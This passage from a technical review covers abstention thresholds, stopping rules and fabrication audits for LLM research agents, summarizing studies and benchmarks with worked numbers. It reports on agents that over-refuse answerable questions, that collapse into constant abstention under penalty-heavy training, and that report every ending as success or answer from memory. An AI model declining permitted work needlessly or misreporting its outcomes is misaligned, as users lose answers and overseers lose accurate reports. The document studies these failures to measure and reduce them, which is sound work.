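Both quantities are in percent. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of about 46%. By the same formula, telling it to answer only above 75% confidence worked more like telling it to answer only above 96%.

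GPT-4o abstained too much even at the lowest thresholds. Moon reports from the same study that it declined to answer 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so a model following the rule would never have abstained at that threshold.

The frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study made the opposite mistake and answered too often. How the prompts offered abstention may explain part of the difference. Kumaran and colleagues made abstention a numbered option that led to help from an oracle, while Kalai and colleagues' prompt only gave it a score. Moon's results show that such wording can matter a great deal, but nobody has run both prompts on the same frontier models.

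Kumaran and colleagues also chose their models and prompts partly by how much abstention they produced. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained only 4% of the time in an earlier phase. With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so they generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Their finding about what drives abstention should still hold despite this selection, but it provides little evidence of how often a designer's first prompt will work.

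Moon summarizes two more studies from 2026 that varied the stakes. In I-CALM, Zong and colleagues found that models' willingness to answer depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors. In RiskEval, from *Are LLM decisions faithful to verbal confidence?*, Wang and colleagues found that raising the stated penalty barely changed how often models abstained.

I-CALM seems to conflict with Moon's own experiment, where raising t had almost no effect even though t is the reward for abstaining in the 2026 wording. Moon suggests that offering any reward may matter more than its size, which would fit both results.

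In all of the studies, models departed from what the stakes or thresholds in their prompts required. Changing the number in the prompt had a considerable effect on GPT-4o and the four frontier models, but little effect in RiskEval or on Moon's small models.

### How far the small models speak for frontier agents

Moon's evidence suggests that model size explains some of the disagreement. In three model families, the larger model responded more to the threshold when Moon supplied the probability. OLMo 2 32B also scored above zero with the plain scoring rule at t = 0.75, which none of the twelve smaller checkpoints did.

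The clearest comparison uses SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. Moon gave 200 of its questions to the final version of each small model. All the small models scored worse than a program that always abstained, as the frontier models had. The frontier models abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75, but none of the small models did.

Similar scores can also have different causes. At t = 0.75, OLMo 3 scored −0.36, close to GPT-5's −0.31. Without a scoring rule, OLMo 3 answered only 6% of these questions correctly, so it should have declined nearly all of them. It still answered 24 of the 200 and got every one wrong. GPT-5 answered about half the questions correctly in Kalai and colleagues' earlier test, so it had many more correct answers to give, and its problem was choosing which questions to answer.

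Moon's work doesn't establish that a frontier agent will ignore the threshold. The finding that a high abstention rate doesn't prove the model is following the threshold is more likely to carry over, because it concerns how to interpret a test. Neither Moon nor Kumaran and colleagues tested agents that search, and a page that seems to answer the question may change an agent's willingness to abstain. Designers can repeat the consistency check with little work by running the agent's own prompt at three thresholds on the same questions and fetched pages.

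The test needs a clear definition of abstention. Under the plain rule in Moon's experiment, the grading model classified 7.7% of replies as abstentions even though their first sentence contained no phrase such as "I don't know". Nearly all the abstentions from OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 were of this kind. Code that searches for a set phrase would miss them, so an agent should record its decision to answer or abstain in a separate field with only two allowed values.

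### Training the model to abstain

Training can change the incentives that Kalai and colleagues blame for guessing. The simplest scheme, used earlier in TruthRL, rewards right answers, penalizes errors and gives abstentions zero. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CalibraRL* that this scheme punishes a hesitant error as much as a confident one, and treats abstaining the same whether the model would probably have been right or wrong.

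Their method is for models that answer from retrieved documents. For each training question, the model writes a group of replies, and a program scores them:

- A right answer earns 1 − 0.5(1 − *c*)².
- A wrong answer earns −1 − 0.5*c*².
- An abstention earns 0.5(2*q* − 1).

Here *c* is the average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. The program uses the other replies in the group to estimate *q*, the probability that the model's accuracy on this question is below 50%. An error scores about −1.41 at 90% confidence and −1.05 at 30%.

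Suppose the model writes eight replies, of which two are abstentions, one is right and five are wrong. With a uniform prior, *q* is about 0.94, so each abstention earns 0.44. If instead five answers are right and one is wrong, *q* is about 0.06 and each abstention earns −0.44. The model therefore learns to abstain only on questions it usually gets wrong.

Zhang and colleagues report better precision and fewer hallucinations on three sets of questions. Calibration error fell by an average of 30.8% across two models and those three sets. The remaining error could still be large, since Llama 3 8B had a calibration error of 0.318 in their preliminary test, and a 30.8% reduction would lower that to about 0.22.

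CalibraRL also doesn't let the designer set a threshold. The run-time prompt just tells the model to answer when it is confident. The rewards imply a rough upper limit on how cautious the model can be. An abstention earns at most 0.5, while an answer given with near-total confidence earns about 1 if right and −1.5 if wrong, so such an answer is worth giving once its chance of being right exceeds 80%. A designer who wanted a 90% threshold would have to change the reward weights and retrain the model.

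Moon describes two attempts to train models to follow a threshold or penalty given in the prompt. In behaviorally calibrated reinforcement learning (Wu and colleagues, 2025), the trained model's decisions remained insensitive to the stated threshold t. In *Honesty over accuracy* (Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025), a single model trained with different penalties responded only weakly to them, but models trained for a single penalty did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high. Training a model for one fixed threshold may therefore be worthwhile for an organization that has one high-stakes use and the means to train a model for it.

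Moon's own training experiment shows how a model can learn to abstain without learning the rule. OLMo 3 7B trained on examples of when to answer and when to say "I don't know" at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered these shares of the test questions:

| Stated threshold | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 17% | 31% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

A model that followed the threshold would answer more questions at 0.3 than at 0.5. Training on four thresholds mostly corrected the order of the answer rates, and the model answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. That version still failed Moon's planned test of whether its decisions matched the rule behind its training examples.

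Both versions also abstained much less often when Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words." At t = 0.75, the share of questions answered rose sharply to about 93%. A research agent's prompt contains many instructions about length and style, and people often edit these instructions, so a designer who relies on trained abstention should retest it after every edit.

The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At t = 0.75, a threshold not in the training examples, its average score rose from −0.054 to +0.088. This result comes from one training run and 500 questions, but it suggests the failure on OLMo 3 isn't inherent to the approach.

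### When training ends in constant silence

Heavy penalties can also teach a model to stop answering. Suppose a model is right half the time, and it earns 1 point for each correct answer, loses 9 for each error and gets 0 for abstaining. If it answers every question, it averages −4 points. The best policy is to answer only when it is at least 90% sure, but it first has to learn to recognize those questions. Abstaining on every question is easier to learn and raises the average to 0.

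The training method can then make this hard to undo. Like many recent methods, CalibraRL trains the model by comparing replies within a group. If all eight replies to a question are abstentions, they earn the same reward, so the comparison provides no training signal. Another part of the training pulls the model towards its original behavior, but the rewards no longer encourage it to try an answer.

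Moon, Che and colleagues (2026) showed that reinforcement learning with an option to abstain can collapse into constant abstention. CalibraRL's negative reward for needless abstention gives some protection, since it applies while the model still answers some of the time. A developer should track coverage on questions the model could answer before training. Accuracy among the answers it gives can keep rising as it abstains more, so that measure won't reveal the problem.

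### Applying the threshold outside the model

With an external threshold, the model is prompted to give its best answer to every question, a separate step estimates the probability that the answer is correct, and code, rather than the model, withholds the answer if that estimate is t or lower. Raising t therefore can't make the system answer more questions, however well or badly the model follows its instructions.

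Moon tried this on the twelve small checkpoints, with recalibrated P(True) as the estimate. The table compares it with the prompt that contained the "I abstain" line:

| Threshold | Answered, prompt | Right, prompt | Answered, external | Right, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

At t = 0.5, the external threshold scored clearly higher for all twelve checkpoints. The checkpoints gave more than six times as many answers with it, and although a smaller share were right, that share was well above the required 50%. At 0.75, the difference between the two methods was too small to establish which scored higher. At 0.9, the external threshold scored slightly higher, but both methods produced so few answers that they scored about the same as never answering.

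P(True)'s advantage at 0.5 seems to come from answering more questions. When Moon compared the two methods on the same number of questions, P(True) wasn't clearly better at choosing which ones to answer.

These results also depended on labels from the test set. Moon split the questions into five parts and recalibrated each part using labels from the other four. No question's own label affected its score, but all the labels came from the same mixture of TriviaQA and PopQA. A deployed agent rarely has labeled questions so similar to the ones it has to answer.

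The threshold did badly when Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA. At t = 0.75, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0. The external system answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if it had answered none. It scored 0.071 below the "I abstain" prompt. If that prompt did about as well on PopQA as always abstaining, only about half of the external system's answers were right, although its users would have expected each answer to have at least a 75% chance of being right.

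Recalibrating on PopQA and applying the result to TriviaQA was much safer. The system abstained more than it needed to, but at t = 0.5 it still clearly beat the prompt, and at 0.75 there was no clear difference. One likely reason is that PopQA includes many obscure subjects, where an answer with a given P(True) is probably less likely to be right. This is a reason to draw a research agent's labelled questions from the hardest topics users ask about. If those questions don't quite match the ones users ask, the agent will tend to decline good answers rather than publish bad ones.

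Skipping recalibration is much worse than doing it with few labels. For the final version of OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, Moon scored the decisions with 1 point for a right answer and −3 for an error:

| Labelled questions used | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (raw P(True)) | −0.887 |
| 100 | −0.042 |
| 200 | +0.023 |
| 2,540 | +0.036 |

Two hundred labels were enough to get most of the benefit here, though they may be too few to certify a low error rate. Even with 2,540 labels, the system scored slightly below zero at t = 0.9, so a designer with a strict threshold needs to check the result at that threshold.

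Some evidence suggests that frontier models also benefit when a fixed procedure determines whether they answer. With 9 points lost per error, GPT-5 scored about −0.8 and Gemini 3 Pro about −0.2 using Kalai and colleagues' two-answer safeguard, compared with −1.34 and −1.50 when the prompt stated t = 0.9. Both tests used SimpleQA, but the prompts may have differed in other ways. The safeguard also has no adjustable threshold, and both models still scored below zero.

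Moon reports that RiskEval and the study of behaviorally calibrated reinforcement learning also found gains from applying a threshold to confidence afterwards. For most research agents, then, the threshold belongs in code. A prompt that names abstention is a reasonable fallback when the designer has no suitable labels and errors would be serious. In Moon's transfer test at t = 0.75, using whichever prompt scored best on TriviaQA, or always abstaining if that scored better, gave better results on PopQA than the external threshold did, but the small models then answered very few questions.

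An external threshold for a research agent also has to keep withheld answers out of the report. The prompt has forced the model to guess, so the draft may contain claims that it would otherwise have left out. If a researcher agent's note still includes a withheld guess, the orchestrator can copy it into the report as a finding. The code should apply the threshold before the researcher agent sends its note, and replace any withheld answer with a statement that the question remains open.

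## Deciding when a research run should stop

A run doesn't have to end when code withholds an answer. The agent may still find a better source or make a weaker statement it can support. It also needs a way to recognize when more searching won't help.

### Six options, ordered by what the user loses

Suppose an agent has drafted the claim that AI tools caused the rise in fabricated references found by the Lancet audit, and the claim falls below the threshold. The agent can:

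1. Search again. The user waits longer but loses no information.
2. Narrow the claim to what the sources support, here that the rate rose more than tenfold between 2023 and the end of 2025.
3. Keep the claim and mark it as uncertain, with the reason.
4. Omit the claim.
5. Deliver a partial report that answers some of the user's questions and lists the others as open.
6. Abort the run and deliver only a notice that explains why.

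Compute use follows almost the opposite order, with another search using the most and aborting using the least. The agent therefore needs a search budget, and moves down the list when it runs out. A claim marked as uncertain still needs a source or a provenance label.

### Four conditions that need different responses

The right option depends on why the agent failed. Many agents report every failure as "insufficient information", which hides the reason from the user.

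| Condition | How to recognize it | What the agent should do | What the report should tell the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources conflict | Fetched pages give different values for the same claim | Look for the original source; if the conflict remains, give both values | Who gives which value |
| A proper search found nothing | The tool worked, the agent tried several wordings, and new queries return pages it has already seen | Stop searching and leave the question open | What the agent searched for and didn't find |
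| The search tool failed | Errors, login pages or unrelated text several times in a row | Retry, then switch tools; deliver a partial report or abort if no tool works | That the search didn't work, with no conclusion about the subject |
| The evidence is too thin | A single weak source, or a passage that supports only part of the claim | Search for a second source, then narrow the claim or mark it as uncertain | How little the claim rests on |

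Confusing the second and third conditions does the most harm. A user who reads "no studies of this drug's side effects were found" may conclude that none exist, when the medical database was actually down. Code can catch many tool failures by checking the fetch log. It can also send the tool a test query with a known answer, which helps when the tool returns useless text.

An agent can notice a conflict only if it finds both sides, so it will miss one if it stops after a single false page. This is another reason to search for contrary evidence on the main conclusions. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark of misleading evidence, distinguishes records that were available from refutations that the agent obtained and used before answering.

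### How errors accumulate over a run

If a run has *n* steps, each step *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ*, and the steps are independent, the whole run succeeds with probability

P = *p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₙ*

Take a run with five steps:

| Plan | Search | Read | Take notes | Write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The product is 0.69, so nearly a third of runs go wrong somewhere even though every step succeeds at least 90% of the time.

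But the steps aren't independent. Later steps work from the output of earlier ones, and a question that is hard to plan for is often hard to search for too. If the failures overlap as much as possible, 90% of runs succeed, because every run that fails at another step is also among the 10% that fail at the weakest one. If no two steps fail in the same run, 65% succeed. A designer can't work out from the five probabilities alone where in that range the agent falls.

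The product would be exact, even if the steps weren't independent, if each *pᵢ* were the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. An agent's confidence scores don't usually measure that. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that well-calibrated confidence at each step doesn't guarantee the same for the whole run.

The product of the steps' stated confidences is too low when failures overlap and too high when the agent is overconfident. If each of the five steps were really five points less reliable than stated, the product would fall from 0.69 to 0.53. Lin and colleagues also measured confidence in runs of up to 50 steps with four models. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs hid overconfidence that appeared only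 in late steps.

Errors can accumulate faster when agents pass on results without their doubts about them. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) calls this a cascading failure, in which the system stores a weakly supported result and then uses it to justify later decisions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes two methods of tracking uncertainty from earlier steps. SAUP weights each step's uncertainty by the agent's situation, and UProp uses sampled runs to estimate how uncertainty carries over between steps. Both need repeated samples, token probabilities or labelled runs, which a designer who rents a model often can't get. A simpler method is to record the agent's confidence, and the reason for it, in the history that the agent reads at later steps.

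When an agent reports uncertainty, the reason matters more than the confidence score. *LProp* (2026) points out that a score alone doesn't preserve the alternatives a later step would need to revise a judgment. A note reading "2,810 papers, 70% confident" is less useful to an orchestrator than "2,810 papers, but one news story opens with more than 4,000".

### Aborting a run that will probably fail

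If an agent could predict early that a run would fail, it could stop and save the remaining computation. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small models on a crafting game and a simulated shopping site. After each of the first six rounds, a simple classifier estimated the chance of failure from the model's internal activations. Code stopped the run if the estimate exceeded a set threshold.

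The thresholds were chosen so that a target share of the runs that would have succeeded passed all six checks. With a target of 90%, aborting runs saved between 24.7% and 60.2% of the tokens, depending on the model and task. With a target of 95%, the largest saving was 45.0%.

Using several checks brings back the accumulation problem. If each of six checks keeps 98% of successful runs, together they keep 98% when they all reject the same runs, but only 88% when no two reject the same run. Ruan and colleagues therefore set the target for the whole sequence. Showing with 95% confidence that the sequence keeps 98% of successful runs requires at least 149 such runs, with none aborted.

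The method needs access to the model's internals, and it saves computation rather than preventing false answers. Research runs also seem harder to predict. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer hard search and expert questions, with up to 80 tool calls per run, and state their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step separated successful runs from failed ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through a run no signal they tested exceeded 0.60.

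They attribute this to agents repeatedly changing direction. On BrowseComp, 86.8% of runs contained at least one detected change. In one example, an agent was looking for a headmaster who became an ambassador, and its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four steps. At the fourth step it combined its earlier search terms, and at the fifth it opened the right man's Wikipedia page. A rule that aborted runs below 60% confidence would have stopped this one just before it found the answer.

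The published precision and recall show what an abort rule would do to 100 typical runs, of which about 62 would fail:

| Confidence checked | Threshold | Failing runs flagged, of 62 | Good runs flagged, of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80% | 38 | 18 |
| Halfway | 90% | 60 | 33 |
| At the end | 80% | 29 | 2 |
| At the end | 90% | 47 | 6 |

These counts are approximate because they come from averages over 15 model-benchmark combinations, but the halfway check at 90% would abort nearly all runs, including most of those that would have succeeded.

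Ruan and colleagues' classifier may have done better because it read internal activations, which Li and colleagues didn't test. The type of task may also matter, since Li and colleagues found halfway confidence more informative on command-line tasks, where earlier actions change files and the agent changes direction less often.

Intervening in a run without stopping it can also do harm. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) found that steering an agent at a random step lowered the scores of runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

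Li and colleagues recommend letting a research run finish and restarting it if the agent's final confidence is low. They compared this with making the agent stop and rethink whenever its confidence dropped during the run. Restarting with a warning that the previous answer was probably wrong gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps on all three benchmarks.

The comparison measured accuracy, which treats a wrong answer and no answer alike. For an agent that is supposed to abstain, each restart gives a wrong answer another chance to pass the threshold. At the 90% threshold, about 24% of failed runs still ended with enough confidence to pass. If an agent can't answer a question and makes ten independent attempts, each with a 24% chance of passing, the chance that at least one wrong answer passes is 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or about 94%. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure may be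 much lower. But a threshold that is safe for one run may still be unsafe for ten, so a designer who allows restarts should calibrate it on the result of the whole procedure.

### When more searching doesn't help

Research agents often keep searching after they have found all they will find. In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) followed seven agents and found that most retrieved few new relevant documents after the first few searches. One agent could have answered after 8 rounds but continued for 23.

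One controller for research agents tracks several signals, including two that are easy to compute. Coverage is the average score across the question's requirements, each scored 1 if the agent has fully met it, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all. Novelty is the share of documents in the latest search that the agent hasn't seen before. The controller uses the signals to let the agent continue, redirect it, or make it stop and answer. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents, the controller on average reduced searches by 14 per question, and accuracy rose by 3%.

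Suppose an agent working on the question about the Lancet audit has found the number of papers but not AI's share of the references. Its coverage is 0.5. If several differently worded searches then return only pages it has already seen, novelty is 0 and the second row of the decision table applies. Searching further is unlikely to help and may do harm, since support for citations fell as search limits rose in Onweller and colleagues' experiment.

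Novelty doesn't reveal a broken tool, though, because random pages score high if the agent has never seen them. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of failure by replacing search results with paragraphs about unrelated questions. The agents recognized the results as useless 97–100% of the time but rarely acted on that judgment. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they mostly kept searching until their budget of eight actions ran out.

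Changing the prompt helped only partly. Telling the smaller models about the budget made them answer at the last permitted action, and doubling the budget roughly doubled their searches on a failed source without improving success. Given a written rule to stop after five useless results, most models followed it only partly or not at all. When code enforced the rule and left answering as the only option, success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 points for four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5.

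A research agent shouldn't copy that rule unchanged, because it forces an answer that often comes from memory. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 114 of the 284 questions where the rule would apply, so about 60% of its forced answers were wrong. A safer rule would disable the failed tool after five useless results and offer a backup or, if there is none, have the agent report that the search failed. The limit of five needs tuning, since Zhang and colleagues chose it for tools that recovered after at most three failures. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar rule in training, ending the search when several results in a row add too little useful information.

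An agent is more likely to stop if it has an acceptable way to do so. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), coding agents often used up their budget on tasks they couldn't complete without outside help. Adding a tool that handed the task to a person cut the share of runs that did this from 34.0% to 6.7%. A research agent could have separate commands for "finished", "partly finished" and "search failed", so it doesn't have to present every ending as a success.

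### Stopping too soon

Agents can also finish before they have enough evidence. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), agents looking for better technical methods tended to settle on the first defensible candidate. A prompt paragraph encouraging them to draw on other fields changed where they started, but they still stopped after one shallow pass. An external loop that rejected premature endings made them continue.

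In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) tested a stricter gate. Before the run, a trusted specification lists the answers the task requires. The agent can finish only if it links each required answer to a valid record in its log and code can recompute the answer from that record. In 66 runs that began with incomplete evidence, the gate allowed no unsupported endings, while an existing controller allowed 40.

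The zero is unsurprising, since the gate checks for almost exactly what the experiment counted as support. The more informative result is that the gate didn't stop agents from completing their tasks. With it, 97 of 132 runs ended with a supported answer, compared with 92 for the controller. The gate used about 4,650 extra tokens per run. Liu's tasks were synthetic lookups and calculations, whereas most claims in a research report are prose that code can't recompute. A research agent would therefore also need a support check.

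Liu also treats a failed check as a reason to continue, not as proof that the agent is stuck. A separate rule determines whether the agent can still recover. A research agent needs the same distinction, or its first rejected draft could end the run.

### How often research agents decline

DeepHalluBench, the benchmark by Zhan and colleagues, tests whether research agents stop when a question has no answer. Of its 100 queries, 50 call for open-ended reports, 25 are BrowseComp questions with short answers, and 25 are unanswerable.

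Its taxonomy, PING, sorts failures into four types. Propagation failures occur when a later step builds on something the agent made up earlier. Intent failures occur when the agent ignores part of the question or pursues something else. Noise-induced failures occur when it retrieves relevant evidence but doesn't use it. Grounding failures are fabrications and misattributions. Propagation affected only 0.2% to 1.8% of the steps in the agents' plans. Ignored conditions were far more common, at 4% to 28% of the conditions in a query. An agent that ignores the altered condition in an unanswerable question may answer the original version instead.

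The published scores and overall refusal rates imply these results for the 50 short-answer questions:

| Agent | Right answers | Declined, answerable | Declined, unanswerable | Wrong answers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 0 | 40 | 0.06 |
| Grok | 6 | 3 | 2 | 39 | 0.16 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 13 | 8 | 25 | 0.24 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | 7 | 32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen | 0 | 12 | 18 | 20 | 0.36 |
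| Salesforce | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Always declining | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0.50 |

Grok's agent declined only 5 of the 50 questions and Gemini's only 7, and all the questions they declined were answerable. Qwen's and Salesforce's agents scored 0.72 and 0.80 on the unanswerable questions but 0.00 on the answerable ones. A program that declined every question would have scored 0.50 overall, higher than any of the six agents.

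The real scores are also slightly inflated, because Zhan and colleagues ran each question twice and counted it as correct if either run was correct. The two runs differed on at most 3 of the 50 questions for any agent, so a single run could score up to 0.06 lower. The refusal counts in the table may be off by a few questions for the same reason.

Zhan and colleagues say that only OpenAI's and Perplexity's agents distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. But by these counts, Perplexity's agent declined more answerable questions than unanswerable ones, while Qwen's declined more unanswerable ones. An agent that hasn't found the answer to an answerable question is right to decline rather than invent one, but the score gives no credit for this. Salesforce's agent therefore gets no points for declining 20 hard questions that it might otherwise have answered wrongly.

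The 0.50 score for always declining also depends on half the questions being unanswerable. If only one in ten were unanswerable, always declining would score 0.10, and OpenAI's agent would still score 0.28. A designer should therefore test an agent on roughly the mix of questions its users ask, and compare it with a program that always declines.

### A guarantee that depends on how the answer is delivered

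Even a simple rule, such as declining to answer when there are no sources, can be hard to enforce once text starts to appear on the user's screen. *No-answer guarantee*, a design record from a project for the website software Drupal, describes a system that delivers answers in two ways. One sends the complete answer at once as JSON. If no source survives filtering, code replaces the answer with a fixed message saying there is no answer.

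The other way streams the answer as the model writes it. The system originally gathered its sources before calling the model, so it could decline without generating anything. In the newer design, the model searches while it responds, and the first words may reach the user before the code can determine whether any usable sources will remain. The code can't retract those words, so the streaming version relies on a prompt that tells the model to say when it lacks sources.

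The developers considered holding back the whole stream until the sources were known. They rejected this because users would notice the delay, and because the system would get stuck when the model used the earlier conversation to answer a follow-up question without searching again.

Those reasons make sense for a chatbot but are weaker for a research agent. Someone who has waited several minutes for a report loses little by waiting for the final check, and the agent can stream progress messages meanwhile. For follow-up questions, the code can count sources from earlier in the conversation, as long as it has kept their text and checks the new claims against it.

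The fixed message also offers only a limited guarantee, because it appears only when no sources survive the filter. One irrelevant page that passes is enough to let an unsupported answer through. A research agent should apply the same kind of gate to each claim and report which of the four conditions stopped it.

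## Testing whether the combined rules reduce fabrication

Even if a citation rule, provenance labels and a threshold each reduce fabrication when used alone, a designer can't infer from that how much they reduce it together. The support check and the threshold, for example, may delete mostly the same claims, in which case adding the second creates more work but removes few additional claims. To measure the combined effect, the designer has to run one agent on the same questions with different combinations of rules switched on.

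A brief search turned up no published experiment that does this with citation and abstention rules in a research agent. A few experiments come close, and anyone planning an audit can learn from their weaknesses.

### The nearest published experiments

*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes Munin, an open-source agent that answers questions from a research group's own collection of papers. Its reading agent must quote the exact sentence that supports an answer or report that it found none. After each answer, code flags any cited paper or link that does not appear in any tool result. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti compared Munin with the model alone and with simple retrieval, which puts the five best-matching documents in the prompt and queries the model once. The collection contained the source for each of the 199 questions.

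| Version | Qwen3.8, coverage | Qwen3.8, selective risk | gpt-oss-20b, coverage | gpt-oss-20b, selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 96% | 60% | 84% | 52% |
| Simple retrieval | 50% | 58% | 13% | 20% |
| Munin | 92% | 5% | 63% | 10% |

With Qwen3.8, Munin answered almost as many questions as the model alone and made far fewer errors. (The paper says at one point that it answered more than 92% correctly, but that is its coverage. It got 87% right.)

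The comparison can't show how much the quotation rule contributed, because no version ran without it. Munin also reads whole papers, searches the web and has about 45 tools. With network access off, Qwen3.8's accuracy fell from 87% to 66%, which means much of the gain came from better access to sources.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* does remove components one at a time, but from a program that checks scientific claims against supplied evidence. Removing the evidence check raised the program's accuracy on the SciFact claims from about 40% to 100%. The paper treats this result as degenerate because the program then gives the same default verdict every time. That verdict can be right every time only if it is the correct label for every graded claim, so the SciFact scores show almost nothing about what each component contributes.

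On the other dataset, a set of biomedical questions called PubMedQA, removing abstention raised the error rate at 80% coverage from 65.6% to 71.7% for GPT-5.2 and left it at 66.3% for Mistral Large. These results only weakly support the paper's conclusion that abstention is the main way the system controls error.

*Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) combines both rules in a system for tax documents and calls them a layered defense. It finds that the system abstains mostly when the retrieved text matches the question poorly. This shows when the system abstains, but not how much either rule reduces unsupported claims.

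### Fixing the questions and the versions

An audit should start with a list of questions that nobody changes after seeing the agent's output. The list should match the mix of questions users ask and include some that have no answer. One way to create unanswerable questions is to alter solvable ones, as Zhan and colleagues did, which takes about half an hour of checking per question.

Fischer and colleagues used a method that needs less work. They asked Munin 50 questions, removed the source papers from the collection and asked again. With Qwen3.8, Munin answered 27 questions correctly when it had the papers. After the papers were removed, it declined 24 of those 27, answered 2 correctly and got 1 wrong. However, it had also declined 42% of the 50 questions when it had the papers.

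The method works only if the agent can't reach the removed papers another way, so Fischer and colleagues turned off network access. They also found that an index of text passages, added after they designed the test, had been invalidating it.

For each answerable question, experts should list in advance perhaps five facts that a good report would contain. This gives the audit a fixed standard for coverage, which matters when an agent simply writes less.

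The designer then runs at least five versions of the agent: one with no rules, one with each rule alone, and one with all three. The model, search budget and available pages should stay the same. Testing the full set with one rule missing is also worthwhile if the budget allows, because a rule that helps by itself may be redundant alongside the others.

*AutoResearchClaw* (2026), which presents an agent that carries out whole research projects, is a useful model for this part because it removes mechanisms one at a time and then two together. The full agent completed all 10 test topics. It completed 6 without its error-repair mechanism, and 4 when debate between agents was also removed. The topics that the weakened versions completed were disproportionately easy, which can make those versions' average quality look too good.

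Every version should therefore be scored on every question, including those where it crashes. In Fischer and colleagues' test of simple retrieval, gpt-oss-20b ended 162 of its 199 runs without a final message. Its selective risk of 20% is based on only 25 answers, and its low coverage could easily be mistaken for caution. An audit needs to count declined questions and failed runs separately.

The designer should also run at least one version twice. In Fischer and colleagues' test, two identical runs of a model without tools, a day apart, differed by 3.5 percentage points. With that much variation, a two-point gain after adding a rule would be weak evidence that the rule helped.

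### Having people check the claims

After the runs, people check a random sample of claims from each report. The judging model inside the agent can't do this, because every claim in the final report has already passed its support check. It would find few or no unsupported claims.

The checkers need to judge separately whether the cited text supports each claim and whether the claim is true according to independent sources. They should be allowed to answer "could not determine" to either question. Somebody has to hide the provenance labels first so that the checkers don't know which version produced the report. Two people should check some of the same claims to measure how often they agree.

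The auditor, not the agent, should decide which sentences contain claims. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a way to train research agents, includes a prompt for this decision. The prompt's criteria are close to those of the strong citation rule, but it also exempts summaries of claims already cited. An auditor should probably drop that exemption, because Singha Roy and colleagues found that conclusions often go beyond their evidence. The companion prompt for checking citations is also too lenient for an audit, because it accepts a source that supports only some of a statement's key points.

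The records also need testing. Fischer and colleagues first found no improvement in the share of Munin's claims that the retrieved text supported, on two models and in three separate runs. The logs had left out some passages the agent had read, so the judge couldn't find the support. With complete logs, the average share of supported claims for Qwen3.8 was 54% under Munin and 28% under simple retrieval. Repeating the experiment hadn't exposed the fault because every run had the same gap. An auditor can check for such faults by adding some claims with known support and confirming that they pass.

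The results belong in one table, with a row for each version and columns for unsupported claims, false claims, coverage and resources used. The last column should include model calls, waiting time and any human checking that the version requires.

### A hundred draft claims

Suppose an agent drafts 100 claims, 70 supported and 30 unsupported. A support check catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 10% of the supported ones. A threshold then removes 20 of the remaining supported claims and 3 of the remaining unsupported ones. The check takes one model call per claim, while the threshold takes ten because it compares ten sampled answers.

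| Stage | Supported | Unsupported | Share unsupported | Calls for this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 70 | 30 | 30.0% | – |
| After the support check | 63 | 6 | 8.7% | 100 |
| After the threshold | 43 | 3 | 6.5% | 690 |

The support check is clearly worthwhile, since it removes 24 unsupported claims and loses 7 supported ones. The threshold does much worse, deleting almost seven supported claims for each unsupported one and using 230 model calls per unsupported claim removed, compared with about four for the support check. By the abstention rule, these deletions are justified only if the designer would set t above 20 ÷ 23, or about 0.87. A value that high might suit a summary of drug interactions but not a background briefing.

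However, the threshold is meant to catch false claims, and this table doesn't count them. Suppose the checkers also find that 9 of the 69 claims left by the support check are false. Six of these repeat errors in their sources and three are unsupported. If the threshold removes five of the claims that repeat source errors and two of the unsupported ones, false claims fall from 9 of 69 (13%) to 2 of 46 (4%). The same 23 deletions remove 7 false claims and 16 true ones, which many users would accept. Auditors who measured only support would have recommended dropping the threshold.

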